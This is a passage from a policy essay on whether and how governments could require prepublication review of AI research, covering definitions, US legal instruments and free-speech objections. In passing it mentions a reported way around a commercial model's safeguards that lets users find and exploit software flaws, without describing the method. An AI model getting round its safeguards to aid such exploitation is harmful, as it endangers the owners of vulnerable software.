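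This works much less well for papers, because a good idea may need only a small experiment. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the transformer paper took $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, those for AdamW, the usual procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, took fewer than $2 \times 10^{19}$, and those for FlashAttention took about $6 \times 10^{20}$. A rule that covered only papers whose experiments took more than $10^{21}$ operations would exempt all three, and about half of Barnett's list. If the agency caught 70% of the other half, the average delay in the base case would fall from 0.54 months to about 0.27.

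The rule's reach also depends on whether it counts operations or hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading the memory needs of training over many chips, took a negligible number of operations to test but used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A computing threshold may catch more papers in future, since Barnett's trend implies that the median innovation (excluding innovations like ZeRO) will take $10^{24}$ operations by 2028. But researchers who want to avoid review could run smaller experiments.

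### The life-sciences model

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in 2012, after a dispute over papers on H5N1 influenza. The term refers to life-sciences research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The policy combined a subject list with an effect test. It applied to work with any of 15 named agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, if scientists could expect the work to produce one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible. Work that met both conditions also had to meet a third, more subjective one, that someone could directly misapply the results to do serious harm.

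The list of agents quickly ruled out research that didn't involve them. A biologist who worked on yeast, for example, could see within a minute that the policy didn't apply, and never had to think about the harder questions.

The 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for such work among the projects they funded. In 2014 a second policy gave the first assessment to the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. The investigator checked the work against the two lists, and a committee at the university or institute then decided whether it counted as dual-use research of concern. If it did, they drew up a plan to reduce the risks, which the funding agency had to approve. A separate 2017 framework covered pathogens that researchers had made more likely to cause a pandemic.

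The May 2024 policy combined these earlier rules. It covered many more agents and created separate categories for dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions had until 6 May 2025 to prepare.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Harvard Medical School told researchers in a notice that the order's definitions superseded the 2024 policy in the meantime.

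The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) supersedes all four earlier policies and drops the list of agents. Nearly any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing now counts. The seven outcomes are almost the same as in 2012:

- making the agent more harmful
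- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". They may fund research that only has the potential to do so, after a review to make sure that the ban doesn't cover it.

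The investigator still makes the first assessment and must now attest to it in writing. If the work might qualify, the investigator and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for cases that investigators missed. If the agency wants to fund a project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments, and sends both to a single independent review body. That body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

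The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, listed the 2024 policy among "inadequate policies that rely on self-reporting". The new policy also relies on self-reporting, but with more checks. The review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, and violators can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

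As of late 2026, the new policy has replaced the old ones but is not fully in operation. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review bodies exist. Privately funded work is mostly outside the policy, though an institution that receives federal life-sciences money must report any such research it does with other funds.

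The policy also differs from prepublication review in that scientists must assess their work at the proposal stage and throughout the project, while stricter review of manuscripts is only something journals "could consider". The test would be easier to apply to AI papers in one respect, because researchers would already have their results.

Dropping the list has made the rules broader and harder to interpret. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal health-preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces complex and subjective ones. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also reports that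 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis was not on the 2012 list, so the original policy would not have covered that work.

### The draft treaty's categories

The draft superintelligence treaty resembles the 2026 policy more than the 2012 one because it describes outcomes and has no equivalent of the 2012 list of agents. Its scope differs between versions.

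| Type of research | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricted if they would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed | Restricted if they improve frontier models' capabilities or the efficiency of AI at all |
| Decentralised training | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, or is designed to evade the computing thresholds | All restricted, as are methods optimised for consumer hardware |
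| Paradigms beyond machine learning | Restricted if they would materially advance towards superintelligence | All restricted |
| AI chips | Better designs and advances in fabrication restricted | The same |
| Application-specific work | Exempt if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities | No exemption in the article |

An author can't apply "significantly" or "dramatically" without a numerical threshold. Scher and colleagues add to the uncertainty by writing in their notes that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. The version on If Anyone Builds It is easier to apply but very broad. It covers the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", so a cheaper way to run an existing chatbot might qualify. It also covers all AI research that doesn't involve machine learning, including work on the logic-based methods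 of the 1970s. Scher and colleagues have reason to worry about other paradigms, since a successful one would probably need much less computing power and so escape the chip controls. But most research on these paradigms is unlikely to lead to superintelligence.

The exemption for application-specific work is meant to keep the restrictions narrow. Its examples include medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and it works well for a group that trains a standard network to find tumours in scans. In harder cases it is close to circular, because an application is exempt only if it doesn't advance general capabilities, which is what the author and the reviewer need to find out.

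The treaty lets researchers ask the Research Controls division about the boundaries of the categories, which the division can also change. An advance ruling may help an author with an ambiguous paper more than clearer definitions would.

### Four test cases

Suppose the university group's new training method is an optimiser, a procedure like AdamW for adjusting a model's weights. A subject list would clearly require the group to submit the paper, but under the 20% rule the answer could depend on who runs the comparison, as it would for Muon, a real optimiser. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimisers with equal care and found that the advantage of Muon and its relatives over AdamW fell from a factor of 1.4 in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned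 Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a factor of about 1.4 from 0.19 to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that researchers adjust the training settings correctly as the models grow. A factor of 1.4 saves 29% of the computation and a factor of 1.1 saves 9%, so at nearly the same model size, the rule would cover Muon on the second study's figures but not on the first's.

Later work hasn't made the decision easier. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified Muon achieved a speedup of 20–30%. That is equivalent to savings of 17–23%, a range that includes values above and below the threshold. The advantage grew with longer training. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon's gain per training step partly or fully disappeared when measured by elapsed time, because each step takes longer. Wen and Hall also warn that two optimisers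 can swap places late in training, so a group that stops its comparison early could reach the wrong answer even if it reports its results honestly.

The agency could settle much of this with a standard test that fixed the model sizes, the data and a well-tuned baseline. Reviewers would still have to guess whether an advantage over that baseline would hold in models much larger than the test allows. A reviewer who believes the advantage shrinks in larger models would approve publication, while one who has seen it grow with longer training would want to hold the paper back.

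Now suppose the group trains a model to prove theorems, rewarding it whenever a computer program confirms a proof, and presents the paper as mathematics. The 20% rule can't be applied, because the paper reports how many theorems the model proved, not how much computation the method saved. Under the 2025 treaty text, one reviewer would exempt the paper as "scientific discovery," while another would object that the same training method might work for programming or any other task where a computer can check the answer. The group may never have tried this, and Scher acknowledges that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The agency could require the group to test the trained model on unrelated tasks before claiming the exemption. This would show whether the model's skills carry over, but not whether another lab could use the method to teach different skills.

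Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, often to make AI safer. Suppose a group of them discovers that part of a network does nothing useful early in training, and that leaving it out until later saves 25% of the computation. If their paper reports the saving, the 20% rule covers it, regardless of the researchers' intent. The life-sciences wording would have the same effect, because it applies to work that "achieves" a listed outcome as well as work that seeks one.

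The case is harder if the authors describe the idle part of the network but don't mention the saving. One reviewer would say the paper contains no training method. Another would reply that a competent engineer could work one out in an afternoon. The agency could avoid the argument by exempting all safety research, but then authors would have a good reason to describe efficiency work as interpretability.

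A new benchmark doesn't itself train a model or save computation, but some benchmarks can be used for training. Scher counts high-quality reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with a built-in way of scoring the model, as data that advances AI capabilities. A benchmark of several thousand programming problems with an automatic grader is such an environment. Scher expects that an agreement would struggle to define improvements in data. He also wants authorities to test models for unexplained gains in capability, which they can't do without good benchmarks. Reviewers would probably all ignore 200 exam questions with secret answers, but they could easily disagree about the programming problems, particularly if the group that wrote them wanted to release the grader.

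An author-based rule would avoid these arguments, but it would treat all four papers the same way. If the group counted as high-risk, it would have to submit all of them, including the exam questions, and otherwise it wouldn't have to submit any.

### Whether a short list could work

Critics can argue that such disputes are unavoidable because AI papers contain no obvious signs of danger. Reviewers can check nuclear research for bomb designs or the critical mass of plutonium, and biology research for the names of dangerous pathogens. But a paper on an important optimiser looks much like a paper on an unimportant one, and the same method can train a tumour detector or a frontier model.

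Experience in the life sciences suggests that danger signs help less than this comparison implies. Biologists had a list of named agents, but the US government replaced it after 14 years with a judgement about consequences. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* notes that most gain-of-function research is mundane, such as helping a pathogen grow better in the laboratory. Someone therefore has to judge whether an experiment is dangerous even when the pathogen is known.

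Supporters of review can reply that the agency only needs to recognise the few dangerous papers that matter most, such as those that introduced the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law. The agency might list possible successors to the transformer, new scaling laws and reinforcement learning methods for reasoning, and exempt all other research. It would have to update the list every few months. The four-yearly review required by the US life-sciences policy would be too slow for AI, since ChatGPT had only just appeared four years ago.

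However, Gundlach and colleagues identified those two advances in hindsight. Biologists can list agents that have already made people ill, while an AI agency would have to describe methods that nobody has invented yet. A 2016 list that included all new networks for processing text would have caught the transformer, but also every other paper on the subject. A narrower list would probably have named improvements to LSTMs, the leading networks of the time, and missed the transformer. Short lists work better for follow-up research, once a first paper has shown which direction is promising, but by then that paper is public. Rivals would also learn from a precise list which methods the government considers most valuable.

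The most workable rule is probably close to the one biologists had in 2012, which would use a broad subject list as a quick filter and then an effect test for the remaining papers. Researchers could post papers outside the listed subjects immediately. They would run the agency's standard test on the others and submit any that scored above its threshold. If a paper didn't fit the test, like the one on theorem proving, they would ask for a ruling. The rule would still miss results like the Chinchilla scaling law, whose benefit hardly shows in small models, unless the agency paid for larger tests.

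## Choosing the legal instrument: grants, export rules, secrecy orders or a new statute

Even a workable definition has no effect until a law requires authors to follow it. The weakest instrument US officials have is a condition on research funding. Export rules also bind private companies, and violating a patent secrecy order or nuclear secrecy law can bring a prison term. Nobody designed these instruments for AI research, and each leaves out most AI papers.

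### Conditions on federal money

Suppose the National Science Foundation funds the university group's work, and the award requires the group to submit any new training method 30 days before posting it. The group accepted this condition with the award, so Congress doesn't have to create an offence. If the group posts early, the foundation can end the award and refuse the next one. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) points out that universities that break such terms also risk claims under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

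A standard clause in Defense Department contracts already forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the work without an official's written approval. One exception is for projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research (Louisiana Tech University, 2019). The department could therefore require approval of every paper from the AI research it pays for by not making that determination at the start of a project.

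Federal policy has discouraged prepublication review of unclassified research since 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. When national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory, the government must use classification. Unless a statute provides otherwise, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of such research if it is unclassified, which rules out prepublication review. In May 2010 the Defense Department issued guidance to keep its own branches from restricting fundamental research, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies.

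Classification would be a poor substitute for review. Under the executive order that governs it, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. They may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Officials therefore could not classify a paper that a company paid for, and it is doubtful that they could classify a grant-funded paper on a better optimiser.

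NSDD-189 is still in force, but it is a presidential policy, so a later president can replace it without Congress. The law firm Mayer Brown sees "cracks" in it. In January 2026 the Education Department opened a new portal for universities to report foreign funding, and the Defense Department announced tighter security for fundamental research in the same week. A bill introduced in September 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research done jointly with certain Chinese institutions. Congress considered but did not enact an amendment requiring universities to track some defence-funded researchers after they left.

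Nearly all these measures control whom American researchers work with and leave them free to publish their findings. They still make prepublication review easier to introduce, because universities are getting used to security terms in unclassified awards, and a duty to submit manuscripts could be added to them.

The larger problem is that companies, which produced most of the innovations on Barnett's list, don't depend on grants. Grant conditions would also miss some academic papers, since some university groups have no federal money. The government could extend the condition to everything a funded university does, much as the 2026 life-sciences policy requires funded institutions to report privately funded work, but that would still leave out companies such as OpenAI and Google.

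### Export rules that stop at publication

Export rules bind companies and universities whether or not they take federal money. The main set is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

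Under these rules, an export can happen inside the United States. Anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Having a conversation or letting someone read the code can count as a release. If the university group's training method were a controlled technology, explaining it to a doctoral student in the group who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa could require a licence.

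Two exclusions exempt ordinary research from the rules. The first, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers published information, including anything posted on a public website. It also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that the author sends to a journal, a conference or a foreign co-author, intending it to become public if accepted. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) explained that the rules don't cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". An agency therefore can't treat posting a preprint as an unlicensed export, because posting it takes it outside the rules.

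The second, section 734.8, is the fundamental research exclusion. It protects results in the months before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. This is why the student at the whiteboard normally needs no licence.

If a company keeps a result proprietary instead of publishing it, the result becomes subject to the EAR. The rules can therefore apply to the methods that frontier labs keep secret but not to the ones that universities post, which is nearly the opposite of what a prepublication reviewer would need.

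Commerce could narrow the exclusion for published information by amending its own regulations, as it has already done twice. Some encryption software stays under control after publication unless its source code meets extra conditions. Certain files for making firearms also stay under control if someone has posted them online in a form ready to load into a machine tool. A third exception, modelled on the firearms one, might cover working code for listed AI training methods. It would not cover papers describing those methods, although a competent engineer could often rebuild the code from the paper.

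The Export Control Reform Act makes such a change harder to justify. Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would fail to limit its spread, and that this is why agencies have imposed few of them. Controls on papers would meet these criteria even less well, because a third of the innovations Barnett studied came wholly from outside the United States.

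The Treasury's sanctions powers are no easier to use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials".

### How a review could cost research its exclusion

Anyone designing a mandate would have to deal with the paragraph on prepublication review in section 734.8. Research keeps its exclusion during a review in three situations: when a sponsor checks that publication won't reveal proprietary information it gave the researchers, when a check for harm to patent rights delays publication only temporarily, and when federal agencies or their research centres review what their own scientists write. None of these covers a review in which the government can forbid a university or company to publish.

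Under the notes to the section, researchers who voluntarily submit their work for government review keep the exclusion if they release it in line with the outcome. Government-funded research under specific security controls, including a review in which the government can withhold permission to publish, qualifies once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. The notes don't mention compulsory review of privately funded work.

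Under the general test, such work would probably lose its exclusion while the agency was considering it, since the authors would not yet be free to publish. The exclusion would return only if the agency cleared the paper. A university's lawyer could reply that the definition of fundamental research refers to restrictions the researchers have "accepted", and that nobody accepts a duty imposed by statute, but few universities would want to test that argument. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, written for staff at a national laboratory, says the exclusion is available only if the project isn't subject to publication approval by sponsors or the government.

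Losing the exclusion only makes a method "subject to the EAR". Whether the group then needs a licence depends on the method, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. Technology that isn't on the Commerce Control List rarely needs one except for embargoed countries and listed organisations, and a general training method is normally not on the list. But an agency that considered a method dangerous enough to hold back from publication would have good reason to want it listed. The foreign members of the university group could then need licences to keep discussing their own result. A statute creating the review could avoid this by stating that submission doesn't affect the exclusion.

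### The 2015 attempt to require approval

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data needed to make or use them. They also exclude public information, but more narrowly. The University of California tells its researchers that information from fundamental research counts as publicly available if scientists ordinarily publish it. The ITAR exclusion for fundamental research applies only to work at accredited US universities and colleges, so a company's laboratory doesn't qualify, and a university loses the exclusion if it accepts restrictions on publication.

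On 3 June 2015 the State Department proposed to make government approval an explicit condition of publishing technical data. Under the draft rule, data would not have entered the public domain if released without authorization from the State Department, the Defense Department's security review office or another authorized official. Release included posting online and speaking at a conference. The department maintained that it was only stating an existing legal requirement more clearly. Universities, gun-rights groups and civil-liberties organisations objected, partly because the rule would also have applied to people who knowingly passed on data that someone else had posted without permission.

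A year later, the State Department adopted other parts of the proposal but left this one for a later rule, and it still has not adopted it. Commerce issued its final companion rule the same day, 3 June 2016, which set the current wording of sections 734.7 and 734.8. The proposal was the only recent test of general prepublication approval under US export law, and the government backed down even though its case for controlling weapons data was much stronger than its case for controlling AI training methods would be. The proposed requirement would also have missed nearly all AI papers, because the State Department's munitions list doesn't cover general training methods.

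### The order and the directive of June 2026

Two federal actions in June 2026 tested how far existing powers extend to AI models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It asks agencies to design a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing new AI models.

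This disclaimer gives papers little protection. It covers only models and only the powers in its own section, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing authority intact. The order doesn't create a review of papers or prevent one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress might consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release, but this too would apply to models rather than papers.

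Ten days later, Commerce used its existing authority to require a licence before any foreign person could have access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, had 90 minutes to comply. The requirement applied to users anywhere in the world and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials were worried about a reported way around Fable's safeguards that would let users find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and said publicly that other companies' models shared it. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

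Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which requires no public rulemaking and tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Commerce relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used the second provision against all foreigners.

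Commerce had also never treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that remote access to software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Rozenshtein (2026) adds in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. He still considered the framework plausible on its face and thought it fit model weights best.

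Even the export rules for weights are unsettled. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to a decision by GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. But Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* notes that the government has stopped enforcing the rule without formally removing it, and parts of it remain in the regulations.

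A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce let selected US organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The dispute ended through negotiation rather than a court ruling. GovCon Wire reports that Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with the government, including one on pre-release access and evaluation.

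A similar letter about a training method would be easier to justify in one way, because a method is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "technology" than a chat with a model is. If a lab kept the method proprietary, Commerce might forbid it to share the method with foreign staff, perhaps including the people who invented it. But the letter would no longer apply if the lab published the method, because the export rules exclude published information. That exclusion fits a preprint much better than a model behind a paid service, since a preprint gives the whole method to anyone who reads it.

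Informal pressure might work where the law doesn't. A company that has just lost its two best products for 18 days would probably think carefully before refusing an official's request to hold a paper. Officials would not have to publish criteria or give reasons, and other researchers might never learn of the request. Such pressure would work only on companies with a lot to lose, so a university group could still post its preprint right away.

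### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order private inventors to keep their inventions secret, even if they have taken no public money. The Patent Office shows the defence agencies applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. In peacetime an order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

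An inventor who knowingly breaks a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the right to a patent. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for the damage the order causes. About 6,000 orders were in force in fiscal year 2022, according to Patent Office figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Many cover inventions the government paid for, but some bind private inventors, who in the 1970s included cryptographers.

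The compensation rule would be worth copying. Under most proposals for AI review, authors bear all the losses from a hold, so the agency has little reason to release a paper quickly. If it had to pay a company for each month's delay, it would probably hold fewer papers and choose them more carefully.

The Act has a weakness as a way to control AI papers, though, because review begins only when someone applies for a patent. AI researchers often post a method without applying for one, and an abstract mathematical idea isn't patentable anyway. US law also gives inventors a year after publication to file, so a group that wanted both a patent and a preprint could post first and apply afterwards, when a secrecy order would have nothing left to protect. If the agency issued many orders on AI methods, companies would probably file fewer applications and keep more methods as trade secrets.

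### Information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to stamp the document or even know that it exists. Mark and Scher emphasise that the Act applies to private and academic research as well as government research.

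Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. A person who only has reason to believe the data will have that effect faces up to ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block publication in advance, as the government did with a magazine in 1979.

Congress loosened the rules on Restricted Data in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations. Officials could then share the data with industry, and could declassify information if its release posed no "undue risk". An AI statute with the same features could let domestic labs read withheld papers, which would suit supporters who want to hold back rivals.

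The current Act covers an AI paper only if the paper contains nuclear data, such as a model trained on warhead designs. Its approach would be hard to copy because it depends on a definition that a physicist can apply alone. Suppose an AI statute made every method that saves at least 20% of training computation secret from its creation. The university group's optimiser would become secret when an experiment showed a saving that large. An optimiser's measured advantage can depend on model size, as Muon's did, so the researchers' choice of model size could affect whether they risked prison.

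Mark and Scher also recognise a practical problem. A leaked nuclear weapon design is of limited use because the public can't easily obtain the materials, but people can share AI research from a personal computer and begin to develop models on one. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcement would depend on continued effort by the intelligence agencies.

### Why Mark and Scher think Congress must act

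Mark and Scher believe that no existing power could support a general scheme for classifying AI research. Their main reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great political or economic significance. The Supreme Court applied it in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a general phrase in the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. Since a 2024 ruling, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes. If the Commerce Department claimed that the export laws let it review AI papers, it would have to defend that claim under both rulings.

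They also reject the Defense Production Act, the basis of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The act allows the president to put government orders ahead of private contracts, punish the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. These powers exist to increase the supply of what the country needs for its defence. Officials might use them to make companies report large training runs, but that wouldn't let them forbid publication.

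Congress would also have to deal with how long agency procedures take. A significant new regulation normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days (sometimes 180), and a second review of up to 90 days. A separate law requires an agency to get approval before asking ten or more people the same questions, so any submission form would need approval. Mark and Scher put that process at up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 once the final 60-day review is included. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, it would fall by a factor of about 2.2 in 268 days. The baseline in a 20% rule could be out of date before the agency had permission to use the form. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures, which already have exceptions for military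 matters and emergencies.

Exempting the agency's rules from public comment would let it act faster, but researchers would lose the chance to point out that a definition is far too broad. Congress could instead fix the scope in the statute and exempt only technical updates, such as new baselines and model sizes.

Events since Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 complicate their conclusion. The June 2026 letter shows that the executive can act against a single company within hours under a law that doesn't mention AI models, and Cremean argues that courts tend to uphold agencies' decisions on exports. Officials who wanted to keep a few proprietary methods from foreigners might therefore not need a new statute. But requiring every author to submit papers, and penalizing those who post without clearance, would be a much larger claim of power and would conflict with exclusions that Commerce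 itself wrote. Mark and Scher are probably right that only Congress could create such a requirement. Rozenshtein similarly argues that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What triggers review | Maximum penalty | Gap for AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant and contract conditions | Recipients of federal money | The terms of the award | Loss of funding; False Claims Act liability | Privately funded labs |
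| Export Administration Regulations | Anyone handling covered technology | Release abroad or to a foreign person | 20 years and $1 million | Published work and most fundamental research |
| ITAR | Anyone handling weapons data | Release abroad or to a foreign person | 20 years and $1 million | General AI methods aren't on the munitions list |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants | A patent application | 2 years and $10,000; loss of patent | Methods that nobody tries to patent |
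| Atomic Energy Act | Everyone | None needed; the data are secret from creation | Life in prison | Everything except nuclear data |
| New statute | Whoever Congress names | Submission before posting | Whatever Congress sets | Work published abroad |

The United Kingdom protects publication by statute. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not use export controls to regulate the ordinary communication of scientific research, or to stop people from making information public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. When making an order, the minister must weigh the need for control against the freedom to publish. In the United States, the equivalent protection is in regulations that the Commerce Department can amend and a directive that a president can withdraw. British scientists are therefore better protected against a casual change in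 the rules, but a minister who could show necessity could already control AI papers without a new act of Parliament.

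## Meeting the free speech objection

If Congress required AI researchers to submit papers before posting them, someone would sue on free speech grounds almost at once. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts regard a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, as the most serious violation of that rule. Researchers could sue without submitting a paper, because people can challenge a licensing scheme for speech without first applying for a licence.

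### Why courts presume against a ban in advance

Punishment after publication leaves the words in circulation, so a jury can compare them with the harm they did. When officials ban something in advance, the public never sees it and can't judge whether the officials had a good reason. People who need an official's approval also start to censor themselves. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit ruling on encryption software, quotes a 1996 report in which software vendors said they avoided criticizing export controls in public because they were at the regulators' mercy.

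In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court ruled that the government generally may not block publication in advance. A Minnesota law let judges close down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and a prosecutor had used it against a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Court struck down the law 5–4 but allowed a few exceptions, mostly in wartime, such as a ban on publishing the sailing dates of troop ships.

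Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In New York Times v. United States (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the administration by six votes to three. In an opinion only a few paragraphs long, the Court repeated that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint and concluded that the government had not overcome it.

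Each justice then wrote separately. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, would have allowed a ban only if publication was sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship already at sea.

Mark and Scher attribute Justice Stewart's wording to the whole Court, but only two justices signed it. Lower courts have used it since, so government lawyers should expect to have to meet it. The Supreme Court could still adopt an easier test, or Justice Brennan's harder one.

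### The hydrogen bomb article

The best precedent for a review of AI papers is a case that the government won and then abandoned. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, finished an article for The Progressive, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to have the technical details checked. Officials concluded that much of it was Restricted Data, the nuclear information that US law treats as secret from its creation, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine replied on 7 March that it would publish unless the government got a court order, and two days later the government got a temporary one.

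In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin gave his reasons for a longer ban on publishing a magazine article. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same information in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, testified for the government that the public literature did not contain the design described in the article. Warren agreed that some of the concepts were new to the public. He also thought it took skill to pick out the relevant facts and put them together correctly, so the article could help a weapons programme even where its sources were public.

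Warren did not think the article was a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large industry and a team of good scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and build a bomb faster. As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left a basic step out of their equation for a chain reaction, an error no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He answered the objection that other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway by saying that "time itself may be very important".

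He then compared wrongly stopping the article with wrongly allowing it. The first mistake would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, though a later court could correct it, while the second might contribute to a nuclear war. He offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives. When they did not agree, he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

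The injunction covered more than the article. In June the editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), a public radio network in Minnesota, that he was not allowed to discuss the article's specific contents or confirm or deny what others had published. He found it hard to explain the case to the public.

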